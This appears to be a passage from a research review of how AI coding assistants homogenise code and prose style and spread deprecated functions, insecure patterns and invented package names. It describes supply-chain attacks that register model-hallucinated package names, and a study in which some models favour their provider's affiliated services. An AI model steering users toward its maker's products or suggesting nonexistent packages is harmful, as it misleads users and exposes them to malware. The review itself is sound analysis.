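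Tamura and Tsugawa also measured the average distance between repositories created in the same quarter. For Python, it fell by about 20% between early 2023 and the third quarter of 2025, from 1.389 to 1.115. Distances in the other languages also fell towards the end of the period, but their earlier trends differed. JavaScript names, for example, had been converging years earlier, then became more varied again in the early 2020s.

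Local habits persisted despite this convergence. In every language except Rust, repositories whose owners had worked on a shared project remained more alike than those whose owners were connected only through other people.

In September 2025, 4% of the Python repositories mentioned an AI tool. Pairs that include at least one such repository make up about 8% of all pairs (1 − 0.96²), so even if the distance in those pairs had dropped to zero, the average would have fallen by only about that much. Most of the 20% fall must therefore come from AI use that the repositories don't mention or from something else. Unmentioned AI use is plausible because many tools leave no trace.

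In *code_transformed*, Xu, Huang and colleagues (2025) found a similar shift in 22,074 repositories linked to scientific papers. The share of Python function names in snake_case rose from 40.7% in early 2023 to 49.8% in the third quarter of 2025, and function names became longer. Language models also tended to use snake_case and longer function names when the researchers had them solve programming problems. But some of these trends started before language models, which may only have sped them up. Fewer naming patterns changed clearly in C and C++.

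The effect may also depend on how people use a model. When the researchers gave models a person's working Python solution to revise, the revisions scored 0.50 to 0.85 for similarity to the original, on a scale where 1 means the same words in the same proportions. Solutions that models wrote from scratch scored 0.21 to 0.27. An agent that writes whole files could therefore displace more of a programmer's style than an assistant that edits them.

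### Other reasons for code to converge

Formatters, which tidy the layout of code, don't normally rename anything, so they can't explain the change in names. Linters, which warn about code that breaks style rules, could explain some of the move towards each language's usual style, since many of them flag camelCase function names in Python. They are a poor explanation for longer names, because they seldom require a function name of 16 characters instead of 14. Neither study separated projects that use linters from those that don't.

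Newcomers could make code more uniform if many learn from the same tutorials. They also use AI for more of their code than experienced programmers do, so the effects of newcomers and AI are hard to separate. Tamura and Tsugawa compared different repositories in each quarter, often written by different people. Following the same programmers over several years would be a better test.

The mix of projects may have changed too. If many recent Python repositories are small programs that call an AI model, they will share names for that reason alone. Xu and colleagues partly addressed this by separating computer science projects from those in other sciences, and snake_case names became more common in both. A change within computer science therefore probably doesn't explain the whole trend, but no similar check exists for the fall in variety across GitHub.

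The dates are also approximate. Tamura and Tsugawa grouped repositories by creation date, but analysed the code as it stood in 2025 or 2026. In about 30% of older repositories, the latest change came more than a month after creation. Some of the difference between the old and new groups may therefore reflect the age of the projects.

### Scientific papers, stories and news

The vocabulary of individual scientific papers doesn't seem to be narrowing. Kosch, Hedderich and colleagues (2026), in *How Did Writing Change At CHI?*, analysed 14,262 papers from CHI, a large conference on human–computer interaction, and found that the words within each paper had become more varied. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) reports that the vocabulary of abstracts on the preprint site arXiv grew faster after 2023 than expected from earlier trends.

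But variety within each paper can rise while papers become more alike, as the four programmers show. Kosch and colleagues tested similarity between papers more directly by counting the four-word phrases that different papers shared. Shared phrasing began to rise in 2021 and had returned to its historical level by 2026. CHI authors could first have used ChatGPT for papers submitted in September 2023, so ChatGPT can't have started the rise.

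*Large Language Models Have Not Yet Transformed Science* (Bekkerman, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared the technical terms in 2.5 million papers from 2015 to 2025. The average distance between papers hardly changed in physics and mathematics. In computer science, it had been falling almost steadily since 2015, as more of the field worked on deep learning.

Standard passages about licensing and authors' roles explain much of why biomedical papers seemed to converge much faster after 2022. The apparent convergence shrank considerably when the researchers removed 105 such phrases. Similarly, a publisher's permission notice created a false trend in shared phrasing in Kosch and colleagues' data until they deleted it.

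The clearest evidence of narrowing concerns the complexity of people's writing. In *The Shrinking Landscape of Linguistic Diversity*, Sourati, Karimi-Malekabadi and colleagues (2025) measured how much complexity varied from text to text among Reddit stories, local news articles and computer science abstracts. Variation declined in all three after ChatGPT's release. It had already been falling among the abstracts, but it then fell nearly three times as fast.

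The researchers also tested whether variation fell after months with more AI text. It did for Reddit and the abstracts, but not clearly for the news articles. The Reddit result is fragile because the test used the previous 20 months of data for each month it analyzed, in a series of only 83 months. In a separate experiment, the researchers had three models polish texts that people had written before ChatGPT, which reduced the variation in complexity by 21% to 50%. AI editing can therefore reduce variation, but the experiment doesn't show how much of the decline AI editing explains.

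AI editing may also remove traces of a writer's first language, but here too the change began earlier. In *Can We Still Trace L1 Signals?*, Utami and Sasano (2026) trained models to read an English abstract and guess which of eight language groups its author belonged to. The better of their two models was right for 73% of papers published up to 2015 and 63% of those from 2023 to 2025. Most of the drop came before 2023, and Utami and Sasano link it to the neural translation tools that became available around 2016. The later drop was small enough to be due to chance, but with only 400 papers from each period, the test could have missed a modest effect.

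I think the evidence for convergence in prose is weaker than the evidence for changes in wording. Bekkerman and colleagues found that 796 of 14,484 common words surged after 2022. In *Students' Statistics Writing Before and After the Emergence of Large Language Models* (2026), uses of "enhance" in student reports rose from 14 to 122. But a newly popular word can add variety. For example, if writers use "explore" 95% of the time and "delve" 5%, a rise in "delve" to 10% increases the effective number of words from 1.2 to 1.4.

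### AI-associated words in speech

An AI-associated word in a paper may have come straight from a model, whereas people in unscripted conversation have to produce the word themselves. Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues (2024), in *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication*, studied 824,634 podcast episodes that a classifier had judged to be spontaneous. For each word ChatGPT favoured, they estimated how often it would have been used without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

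Between 13 and 18 months after ChatGPT's release, "delve" was about 44% more common in science and technology podcasts than researchers estimated it would have been without ChatGPT. Of the 36 words most typical of ChatGPT, 28 became more common, though the increase was statistically clear for only 13. The researchers found no such rise when they repeated the analysis with false, earlier release dates.

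They also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot that used one of two synonyms, such as "mug" or "cup". The participants then described new pictures aloud without the chatbot, using its word 58% of the time and the alternative 23% of the time. Only 3% of participants had noticed the pattern. An assistant can therefore influence people's words even when they never accept a suggestion.

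In *Model Misalignment and Language Change*, Anderson, Galpin and Juzek (2025) found a smaller rise across 22 million words from 17 podcasts. Use of 20 AI-associated words rose by about 23% on average, while use of their synonyms hardly changed. Six of the 20 words became less common, and the paper has no estimate of what would have happened without ChatGPT.

Some of these changes didn't last. By the end of Yakura and colleagues' data in April 2026, "delve" was 15% less common in science and technology podcasts than expected without ChatGPT, although "boast", "meticulous" and "showcase" were still more common than expected. *Human-LLM Coevolution* (2025) found that "delve" peaked in arXiv abstracts in early 2024, around when researchers began to notice its link with AI, so people may have started avoiding it. Newer models also use it less, according to *Beyond Via* (2026), so it isn't clear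 how much of the fall came from people changing their habits.

### Whether another provider's model would restore variety

If one assistant makes its users write more alike, spreading them across several providers might help, but only if their models tend to make different suggestions. If two of the four programmers switch to an assistant that favours the second way of opening a file as strongly as the first assistant favours the first, the effective number for all files rises from 2.6 to 3.3. If both assistants favour the first way, the number stays at 2.6.

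Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025), in *Artificial Hivemind*, found that different models often give similar answers. They gave 25 models 100 open-ended prompts and collected 50 answers per prompt from each. The average similarity between answers from different models ranged from 0.71 to 0.82, and models from different companies sometimes used the same phrases. Jiang and colleagues suggest shared training data or contamination with other models' output as possible causes, but they didn't test either.

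Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026), in *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, object that any two sensible answers to the same question will look alike on this measure. Even answers with different ideas scored above 0.8 20% to 32% of the time. In one of Jiang and colleagues' tests, 61% of answers from the same model scored that high, so the objection doesn't explain all of the similarity.

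There was also no comparison with people. In Schaeffer and colleagues' own test, 80.5% of answers to a prompt for a metaphor about time compared it to a river, but people have long used that metaphor too. Without human answers to the same prompt, one can't tell whether models are less varied than people or reproduce a common preference.

Tamura and Tsugawa cite a 2025 comparison by Wang and colleagues, who found that five models wrote code in relatively similar styles that differed consistently from human code. That suggests switching providers would restore only part of the variety in programmers' code.

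Changing the instructions may help more. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet who avoids clichés, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose, the most common idea appeared in about 35% of the answers they could classify, down from 48%. But the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly increase, and the researchers didn't test whether the answers were good.

### Telling retraining from one-way influence

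All of these trends could occur even if no developer ever retrained a model on the affected text. Suppose an assistant that never changes raises a pattern's share from 50% to 70% among its users. If half of all programmers adopt the assistant, the overall share rises to 60% and then stops. If retraining strengthened the pattern, the share would keep rising after adoption levelled off. But it could also keep rising because existing users relied on the assistant more, so the timing of the rise alone can't show that retraining caused it.

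A provider could run a better test by listing several hundred pairs of equally good names or idioms and randomly picking one from each pair for its assistant to favour. Linters, newcomers and earlier trends should affect the picked and unpicked options equally on average. If models that other companies later trained on public code also favoured the picked options, the preference would have spread through that code, provided those companies hadn't trained directly on the assistant's output. The test would show the preference growing only if those models favoured the picked options more strongly than the original assistant did, and their users wrote them more often.

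None of the studies of code, prose or speech tracks a habit through a later model's training in this way. The history of "delve" is evidence against the idea that such habits grow automatically. Later training data probably contained more uses of the word, yet Yakura and colleagues found that GPT-5 had a much weaker preference for it than earlier models. They attribute the change to OpenAI's response to public attention. Longer function names are less likely to attract such attention, so model developers have less reason to correct them.

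## How outdated interfaces, insecure patterns and invented packages spread

Longer function names do little harm if they spread, but the same feedback loop can also spread calls to outdated functions, insecure code and the names of nonexistent software packages. Most of the evidence covers single steps in the loop, such as what models write after seeing old code, rather than full rounds of retraining. These problems also face different obstacles to spreading, since a program that needs a nonexistent package usually fails straight away, while an outdated call can keep working for years.

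### Why assistants suggest outdated functions

Programmers rely on libraries, which are collections of ready-made functions. A library's interface is the functions it offers and the way to call them. When maintainers replace a function, they usually deprecate the old one first, which means it still works but they advise against using it and plan to remove it. For example, the maintainers of the machine-learning library PyTorch deprecated torch.gels in August 2019 in favour of torch.lstsq, then deprecated torch.lstsq in June 2021 in favour of torch.linalg.lstsq.

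A function's replacement starts with almost no examples in public code. Suppose programmers add 1,000 calls a year, all to the old function for five years and then 80% to its replacement. A year after the replacement's release, public code contains 5,200 old calls and 800 new ones. The new calls take more than eight years from the release to catch up. Programmers also update existing code, but slowly. *LLMs Meet Library Evolution* (Wang, Huang and colleagues, 2024) cites an earlier finding that programmers eventually upgraded only 22% of outdated calls. Even if they upgraded that share of the first 5,000 calls immediately, the replacement would need almost five years to catch up. By then it may be outdated itself, as torch.lstsq was after less than two years.

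Wang and colleagues tested how often models suggest deprecated functions. They collected 145 pairs of old and new functions from eight Python libraries, then searched public repositories and found 9,022 examples that used an old function and 19,103 that used a replacement. Many of the replacements were therefore already as common as the functions they replaced. The researchers cut off each example just before the function call and had seven models, including GPT-3.5, write the next line.

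The models called either the old function or its replacement in only 9% to 23% of cases. When they did, they chose the old one 70% to 90% of the time after code that had originally used it, compared with 9% to 18% of the time after code that had used the replacement. The prompt stopped before the call, so the models must have picked up other clues, such as variable names and nearby functions. They may also have seen some of the same files in training and remembered how the line continued.

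A programmer who maintains an old file can get suggestions to use an outdated call even from a model whose training data contained the replacement more often. If she accepts one and publishes the file, later training data contains another recent example of the old call.

All seven models also used old functions slightly more often than people had, though for one model the difference was only 0.3 percentage points. Where CodeLlama-7b called one of the two functions, the original programmers had used the old one about 30% of the time, and the model used it 34% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the figures were 29% and 37%. (The programmers' shares are calculated from the published rates.) This could be a small amplification in a single step, or the models may simply have trained on older code than the test contained.

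Models seem to use outdated functions most often when a library has changed only slightly. PyTorch moved many functions to a different part of the library without changing how programmers use them, so the code around an old call looks much like the code around a new one. The models used PyTorch's old functions roughly 50% to 70% of the time, compared with about 20% or less for NumPy, a library for numerical work.

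Wang and colleagues tried two remedies on suggestions that contained a call to an outdated function. Swapping in the new function's name and letting the model finish the line fixed more than 85% of them in the models they could modify. Adding an instruction to use the replacement worked less well. Looking up current documentation gives a model similar information, so it may not be enough when the surrounding code leads the model toward the old function. However, the models tested date from early 2024 or before, and newer ones follow instructions much better.

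### Favoured libraries and languages

Models also favour established libraries over newer ones. *A Study of LLMs' Preferences for Libraries and Programming Languages* (Twist, Harman and colleagues, 2025) gave eight models 525 Python tasks without saying which library to use. Each model used only 32 to 39 libraries across all the tasks. The data-analysis library pandas appeared in 58% of the tasks. Polars, a newer library with similar functions and a faster-growing following on GitHub, never appeared. The reference solution didn't use NumPy in up to 45% of the tasks where a model imported it.

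The researchers also asked the models for the first code of several new projects. For a web server, 88% of responses used Flask, released in 2010, and 9% used FastAPI, released in 2018. Five other projects, such as a fast trading platform, needed high performance. Python is usually a poor choice for such work, but it was the most used language in 23 of the 40 combinations of model and project. No model used Rust, which is designed for high performance. When the researchers asked the models to recommend a language for each project, the top recommendation matched the language the model used most in only 7 of the 40 cases. Programmers may therefore get a more suitable language by asking an assistant to recommend one before it starts coding.

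A well-known library can be a sensible default because it is reliable and well documented. Popularity also affects how well an assistant works. In *The Matthew Effect of AI Programming Assistants*, Gu, Liang and colleagues (2025) had five models attempt 3,011 programming puzzles in nine languages and submitted the programs to the puzzle site's automatic judge. DeepSeek-V3, the best model, solved 80% of the puzzles in Python but only 24% in Erlang and 21% in Racket, which are much less popular. Gemini 2.5 Flash solved 68% in Python and 1% in Erlang, where 94% of its programs didn't compile.

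Gu and colleagues then used three coding assistants to build 17 applications with six combinations of frameworks (libraries that supply a program's overall structure). The experimenter helped only by passing error messages back to the assistant. Applications built with popular combinations, such as React with Express, often worked within three attempts, while those built with less common ones, such as SolidJS with Actix, often took more than five or never worked.

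The "Matthew effect" in the title of Gu and colleagues' paper is a cycle in which popular tools get better AI support and so become more popular. The cycle only works if programmers switch tools because of this support and the extra code they publish improves later models. Gu and colleagues measured the gap in support but not either of these steps, and they acknowledge that the effect of AI is hard to separate from the popularity these tools already had. Twist and colleagues also argue that a feedback loop exists but did not measure one.

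Coding agents use a wider variety of libraries when they work in existing projects. Twist and Zhang (2025), in *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests*, examined 26,760 pull requests by five agents in 1,832 public repositories and found imports of 3,988 different external libraries. Only 1.3% of the pull requests added a library that the project had not already listed as a dependency, so most of the variety probably came from libraries that earlier developers had chosen. An agent that follows those choices helps preserve them, which would slow any drift towards a few libraries. New projects offer less protection because the model chooses the libraries itself.

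Some preferences may depend on who made the model. In *Do LLMs Favor Their Providers?*, Catal, Wolf and colleagues (2026) gave 13 models tasks that needed an outside service, such as storage or translation, available from several companies. Ten of the models came from companies with ties to one of those services. Six of the ten chose the affiliated service significantly more often than the three unaffiliated models, by up to 18.8 percentage points. When the models worked as agents and wrote whole repositories, the largest difference was 39.2 points.

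In the most extreme case, when an agent chose the affiliated service in the first main file, the same company's services appeared in 90.3% of later files whose tasks didn't depend on that choice. The early choice may have spread through the project without any retraining, but a model that always favours one company would also produce a high figure.

### Insecure patterns

Insecure code can look ordinary. For example, a program might build a database query that includes whatever the user typed in a name field. If the user types database commands instead of a name, the program may run them, an attack called SQL injection. People wrote code like this long before assistants existed, and models have trained on it.

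In *Taught by the Flawed*, Xia and Alalfi (2025) scanned 113,811 Python functions from a dataset of public code and found possible security problems in 6%. They then trained one small model on all the functions and another on only those the scanner had passed. When asked for a function that looks up a user in a database, the first model inserted the name directly into the query, while the second used placeholders, which keep the name separate from the commands. This is consistent with models copying insecure patterns from training data, but the two models gave usable answers to only one of five prompts, and Xia and Alalfi call the evidence weak.

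Attempts to remove such flaws provide better evidence that training matters. *On Fixing Insecure AI-Generated Code through Model Fine-Tuning and Prompting Strategies* (2026) reports that fine-tuning improved security more consistently than the other techniques it tested. On its measure, the improvement was 88% for Go code and 70% for JavaScript. The data a provider uses for fine-tuning can therefore make a large difference to security, but this doesn't show how much harm the flaws in ordinary public code do.

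However, *SoK* (2025), a review of security in AI coding, reports that fine-tuning can make vulnerabilities worse, and that insecure patterns in training data carry over into what models write.

The evidence is mixed on whether assistants make people's finished code less secure. *Security Vulnerabilities in AI-Generated Code* (Schreiber and Tippe, 2025) describes one experiment in which people with an assistant introduced more vulnerabilities and felt more confident in their work, and another in which people with an assistant wrote more secure code.

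Some insecure AI-generated code reaches public repositories, where model developers can collect it for training. In February 2024, Schreiber and Tippe searched GitHub for files with comments crediting an AI tool such as ChatGPT or Copilot. A security scanner found 4,241 weaknesses in 7,703 files, but identified none in about 88% of the AI-generated code. The study had no comparable sample of human code, so it doesn't show that AI made public code less secure on average.

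No published study appears to have tracked security over several rounds of retraining on AI-written code. The five-round experiment by Song and colleagues measured whether programs gave the expected answers, but a program that does can still be open to attack. *Chasing Shadows* (2025) describes ten generations of retraining, each on code written by the previous model. The programs came to vary more in how predictable they were to a language model, which suggests that errors were building up. The paper says this might introduce vulnerabilities but didn't test for them.

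Repeated revision by one model is a different process, but it gives some reason for concern. *Security Degradation in Iterative AI Code Generation* (2025) reports that critical vulnerabilities rose by 37.6% after a model revised the same programs five times. New vulnerabilities appeared even when the model was told to improve security, often while it was fixing more obvious problems. An agent that keeps editing a file could add flaws in the same way before the code reaches a training set.

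### Invented package names

Programmers usually install a library as a package, which they download by name from a public registry such as PyPI for Python or npm for JavaScript. Models sometimes name packages that don't exist. *The Range Shrinks, the Threat Remains* (Churilov, 2026) suggests that some of these names come from people, because tutorials often refer to packages informally. Models may also apply a naming convention too broadly. For example, programs built with the Ember framework import @ember/service, which looks like a separate package but is part of Ember's main one.

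Invented package names are a security risk because almost anyone can upload a package under an unused name. If an attacker uploads malicious code under a name that an assistant suggests, people who follow the suggestion may install it. This is a supply-chain attack, which reaches its victims through software they depend on. Attackers benefit mainly from names that models repeat, because they can't predict a name that a model invents only once. If several companies' models repeat the same name, the attack can reach users of all of them.

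In the first large study of invented packages, Spracklen and colleagues generated 576,000 code samples with 16 models released by mid-2024. On average, 5.2% of the packages named by commercial models didn't exist, compared with 21.7% for open models. They counted 205,474 different invented names, and 81% of them were each produced by only one model.

Churilov repeated the test in April 2026 with five models released between October 2025 and March 2026, including Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini. In the corrected results from November 2026, the share of package mentions that were invented ranged from 3.6% to 5.0% across the models. The only open model, DeepSeek V3.2, no longer stood out, at 4.8%. But the best of the five did no better than the best model of 2024.

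The correction shows how easily such studies can overcount. Earlier versions reported rates of 4.6% to 6.1%, partly because they relied on old package lists and counted correct import statements as errors when a package's name differs from the name used to import it. Djire, Barr and colleagues (2026) found in *Evaluating Inference-Time Defenses against Package Hallucination in LLM-Generated Code* that some studies had also counted Python's built-in modules as invented packages, which raised the rate by up to 9.4 percentage points.

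All five models in Churilov's test invented the same 104 package names. These made up less than 5% of the 2,282 distinct invented names but accounted for 42% of the times a model named a nonexistent package. The overlap could come from shared training data, including earlier models' output, or from similar guesses about how packages are named. The results fit either explanation, so they aren't evidence that invented names have already spread through the feedback loop.

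To spread that way, an invented name has to appear in published files and stay there long enough for a developer to collect them for training. Models repeat invented names they see. When Djire and colleagues put invented package names into prompts for eight small open models, the share of invented packages in the answers rose by up to 45 percentage points. An invented name in a project's setup instructions could have a similar effect on an assistant that reads them. Both studies measured what models write, but neither measured how often invented names reach repositories.

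Code that needs a nonexistent package normally fails to run, so a programmer is likely to notice and correct it before publishing. The invented name can last longer in a tutorial or in untested code. The code can also start to run if someone registers the name. In about six months, people registered 25 of the 2,282 names. At least one of these packages had contained malware, though Churilov didn't inspect most of them, and researchers sometimes reserve names to keep attackers from using them. The models also suggested at least 23 names whose packages had already hosted malware that the registries removed.

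Churilov's list of shared names had been public by mistake for those six months, so it was possible to check whether attackers had used it. People registered none of the 87 published names, compared with 2 of 101 similar unpublished ones. The groups were too small to rule out a modest effect, but publication didn't lead to a rush of registrations.

### What each check can stop

Programmers and AI developers can check code before they publish it or train on it. The table shows how the usual checks treat each kind of content.

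| Check | Outdated call that still works | Insecure pattern | Invented package |
|---|---|---|---|
| Syntax check | Passes | Passes | Passes |
| Running the code | Passes | Passes | Fails unless someone has registered the name |
| Tests | Passes | Passes unless a test imitates an attack | Fails unless someone has registered the name |
| Deprecation warning | Warns but doesn't block | No effect | No effect |
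| Registry check | Passes | Passes | Fails unless someone has registered the name |
| Security scanner | Usually passes | Catches known patterns | May catch known malware |

Compilers for some languages reject programs that import missing packages. Python's compile step checks only syntax, so the compile filter in Song and colleagues' experiment would have accepted a program that imports a nonexistent package.

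Outdated calls pass most checks because the checks ask whether code works or is safe, and a deprecated function may be both. Song and colleagues describe any such check as changing the weights of the training data. If a share p of a model's code uses the old function, and a check passes old and new calls at rates r and q, the old function's share of what remains is

p × r / (p × r + (1 − p) × q)

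If p is 30% and everything passes, the share of old calls stays at 30%. If the check rejects half of the old calls and none of the new ones, the share falls to 18%. If retraining then reproduces the mix of calls in the remaining code exactly, two more rounds of the same check would lower the share to 10% and then 5%. An imperfect check can therefore reduce the share of old calls, as long as it rejects them at a higher rate than new ones.

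Removing an old function from a library is the most forceful way to stop its use, because calls to it then fail. But a project can keep using an older version of the library. Twist and Zhang found that when agents added a dependency, they specified a version 75% of the time. This is good practice because it prevents updates from breaking the project without warning. But if the specification rules out newer versions, outdated calls also keep working.

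To avoid inventing packages, an assistant can consult the registry while it writes. In Djire and colleagues' tests, giving a model information from the registry before it answered lowered the rate of invented packages in only 18 of 32 combinations of model and language. *PackMonitor* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a stricter method. Whenever a model starts writing an installation command, a program blocks any continuation that can't lead to a name on an approved list. This reduced invented names in those commands to zero and added at most 0.3 seconds per response. The method doesn't cover import statements, and it allows any malicious package that is on the list.

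A similar check could catch outdated calls, but it would need a list of every deprecated function and its replacement. Registries already list their packages, but deprecations are scattered across each library's documentation and change logs. Wang and colleagues spent about three working days collecting 247 pairs of deprecated functions and their replacements from eight libraries. If maintainers published such lists in a standard form, assistants could replace old calls before suggesting them, and AI developers could measure how many remain in their training data.

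## Telling users' preferences from habits the assistant taught

When two idioms work equally well, a provider could train its assistant to use the one programmers prefer. But the provider's records show only what programmers accepted or typed after months of seeing suggestions. A programmer who accepts the newer idiom every day may have liked it for years or may have picked it up from the assistant.

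### One log, two explanations

Suppose an assistant always suggests the newer of two ways to open a file, and 70 of 100 programmers end up writing it. The log looks the same whether all 70 would have written it anyway, or only 40 would have and the suggestion persuaded half of the other 60.

Mendler-Dünner, Ding and Wang (2022) prove in *Anticipating Performativity by Predicting from Predictions* that if a model always makes the same prediction in the same situation, no amount of data can separate the effect of the prediction from the effect of the situation without further assumptions. Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij (2024) reach a similar conclusion in *Evaluating and Correcting Performative Effects of Decision Support Systems* about what people would do if a company had never deployed its system. To find out, the company has to run experiments or measure something that accounts for the system's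 whole effect, both where people use it and where they don't. For a coding assistant, that would probably include what the programmer was about to write when the suggestion appeared.

Copilot's logs don't record what programmers are doing when they see a suggestion. Mozannar and colleagues had the 21 programmers in their earlier study review their sessions and label what they were doing at each moment. With these labels, a model predicted acceptances with 84% accuracy, up from 62% without them. The logs therefore omit much of what determines whether people accept a suggestion, and even the labels don't show where a preference came from.

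### Withholding suggestions at random

The simplest experiment is to hide a random share of suggestions and record what programmers type instead. The provider still has to generate and log the hidden suggestions so that it can compare them with similar ones that programmers saw. If programmers write a newer idiom 70% of the time when they see it suggested and 60% when the suggestion is hidden, seeing the suggestion raises the idiom's use by 10 percentage points.

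Ordinary filters don't provide this comparison, because they hide the suggestions users are least likely to accept. But a filter with a cutoff can partly substitute for it. Copilot's 2022 filter hid suggestions that scored below 15%, and the situations in which suggestions scored 14.9% and 15.1% should be nearly alike. If programmers wrote different code on either side of the cutoff, seeing the suggestion was probably the reason. Mendler-Dünner and colleagues warn that, without stronger assumptions, this kind of comparison is reliable only near the cutoff.

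Another problem with withholding help for longer is that people avoid working without it. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, had developers submit tasks and randomly assigned each one to be done with or without AI. Between 30% and 50% of the developers said they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned to be done without it. METR was measuring speed, but missing tasks could also bias a comparison of idioms. Hiding an occasional suggestion is less likely to drive people away.

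### Varying which suggestion appears

A provider can also vary which idiom the assistant suggests, so that users never lose its help. The provider then has to account for the assistant suggesting each idiom more often in some places than in others. Suppose the assistant suggests the newer idiom with a probability of 20% in old projects and 80% in new ones. The table shows how many programmers then write the newer idiom.

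| Suggestion | Old projects | New projects | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newer idiom | 10 of 20 | 64 of 80 | 74 of 100 |
| Older idiom | 32 of 80 | 14 of 20 | 46 of 100 |

Within each kind of project, suggesting the newer idiom adds only 10 points to its use (from 40% to 50% in one, and from 70% to 80% in the other). The gap in the totals is 28 points because the assistant mostly suggests the newer idiom in projects where programmers were already likely to use it.

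Inverse-probability weighting corrects for this by giving more weight to suggestions that were unlikely to appear:

estimated share if everyone saw suggestion a = (1/n) × sum of y/p over the cases where a appeared

Here n is the total number of cases, y is 1 if the programmer wrote the newer idiom and 0 otherwise, and p is the probability that the assistant would suggest a in that case. When a is the newer idiom, the estimate is (10/0.2 + 64/0.8) / 200, or 65%. When a is the older one, it is (32/0.8 + 14/0.2) / 200, or 55%. The difference is 10 points, which is correct.

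The provider needs to log p, the probability of showing a suggestion, when the suggestion appears, because it may not be able to reconstruct p after changing the model. An assistant that samples its suggestions already produces the necessary variation. If it always shows its top choice, the alternatives have a probability of zero, and weighting can't recover responses to suggestions that nobody saw. When p is very small, a few unusual people can change the result, since at 1% each programmer counts as 100.

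*The Value of Personalized Recommendations* (2025) describes an experiment of this type at Netflix, with eight groups of about a million users each. For five weeks, Netflix replaced some of each group's recommendations with more titles from one category, such as television series or titles in a particular language. The changes in what people saw were no larger than those in the company's routine tests, so useful variation doesn't have to make a service noticeably worse.

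Personalisation can complicate such experiments. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) considers how a platform may revise its estimate of a user's tastes after an experiment changes the user's feed. Similarly, if a coding assistant adapts to each programmer, a randomly chosen suggestion could affect its later suggestions. The provider could avoid this by not using responses from the experiment for personalisation.

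### Comparisons over time

Code that programmers wrote before using an assistant is direct evidence of their earlier habits. Suppose they used a newer idiom in 30% of their files before adopting the assistant and 60% a year later. If programmers without an assistant went from 30% to 50% over the same year, perhaps because the official documentation changed, the assistant added about 10 percentage points.

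A difference-in-differences estimate assumes that, without the assistant, the code of people who adopted it and people who didn't would have changed by the same amount. The method doesn't work for people who learned to program with an assistant, because they have no code from before they used one.

Researchers can strengthen the comparison when people adopt a tool at different times. *Speed at the Cost of Quality* (He, Miller and colleagues, 2025) compared 806 projects that adopted Cursor on various dates with 1,380 similar projects that did not adopt it during the study. Projects that adopted Cursor added three to five times as many lines as usual in the first month, but this effect disappeared after two months. The code's complexity rose by 41% and stayed higher. A study of idioms would also need to run for many months, because the first effects may not last.

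He et al. dated adoption by the first appearance of a Cursor configuration file, which doesn't show when each programmer began using suggestions. Teams also choose when to adopt a tool, and a team that starts using Cursor because it is about to rewrite its code might have changed its idioms anyway.

An outage or ban takes that choice away. *Beyond Code* (2025) argues that a sudden loss of access therefore gives more precise estimates than gradual adoption. Italy banned ChatGPT in spring 2023, but *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology* (2023) suggests some programmers got around the ban with VPNs or the Tor network, which can hide a user's location. Researchers also need to check that their method doesn't find an effect when there is no ban. *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024) repeated its analysis on two four-day periods in April 2022, a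 year before the ban.

In a more recent case, people lost access to one AI model but could still use others. On 12 June 2026, a US export control directive suspended access to Claude Fable 5 for 19 days. *Higher-Scoring Coding Models Did Not Get More Work Done* (Hua, 2026) followed 297 developers who had used it. The share of their pull requests that named Fable 5 fell from 82% to 1%, and most named the older Claude Opus 4.8 instead. The share of pull requests merged within a week hardly changed.

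The same pull requests could show whether developers' coding idioms changed when the model did. But Fable 5 had been available for only three days before the suspension, so developers had little time to form habits. If an agent wrote most of the code, a change in idiom could also reflect the agent more than the developer.

### Estimating influence from successive models

Hardt's method for calculating the feedback strength b from three successive models doesn't require an experiment. In the earlier two-idiom example, the first three models had log-odds of −2, −1.4 and −0.92, or 12%, 20% and 28%. The first increase is 0.6 and the second is 0.48. If the stable signal s stays the same, it cancels out when one subtracts one round from the next, so each increase is b times the previous one:

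b = 0.48 / 0.6 = 0.8

s = −1.4 − 0.8 × (−2) = 0.2

So 55% of programmers would choose the newer idiom without the model's influence. The provider can calculate this long before retraining settles, but only if programmers' tastes and the model's influence stay the same between rounds. The table shows three explanations that would each produce the same three models, apart from rounding.

| What happened | s, first round | s, second round | b, first round | b, second round |
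|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changed | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Tastes changed | −0.4 | −0.22 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Influence changed | 0 | 0 | 0.70 | 0.66 |

In the second explanation, most programmers prefer the older idiom, and the share who would choose the newer one rises from 40% to 45%. Feedback contributes only 0.3 (0.5 × 0.6) to the second increase, and the change in tastes contributes the other 0.18. In the third explanation, programmers have no preference, but a slight fall in the model's influence makes it look as if they do.

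A fourth model would hardly help to choose between the first two explanations, because it would use the newer idiom 37% of the time if nothing changed and 38% if tastes kept changing at the same rate.

Small measurement errors can also distort these estimates. If the provider overestimated the second model's share by 0.8 percentage points, it would calculate b as 0.66 and s as −0.03, so programmers would seem to slightly prefer the older idiom. Later rounds are even more sensitive to errors because the increases shrink as retraining settles.

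Even with perfect measurements, s includes every influence that doesn't depend on the current model, such as lasting habits from earlier models, so it may not be a preference that programmers had before they used an assistant.

### Habits that remain without suggestions

Briefly hiding suggestions has the same limitation. Suppose regular users write the newer idiom 70% of the time with suggestions and 60% when the assistant briefly hides them, while comparable people who have never used the assistant write it 50% of the time. Visible suggestions add 10 points, and a habit from earlier suggestions adds another 10. A provider that relied only on briefly hiding suggestions would mistake that habit for a preference.

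To measure the habit, the provider needs either new users or a holdout group that goes without the assistant for months. New users are the easier option, but they may be less experienced, and many will have used another company's assistant. Even people who have never used an assistant may have learned from AI-written code.

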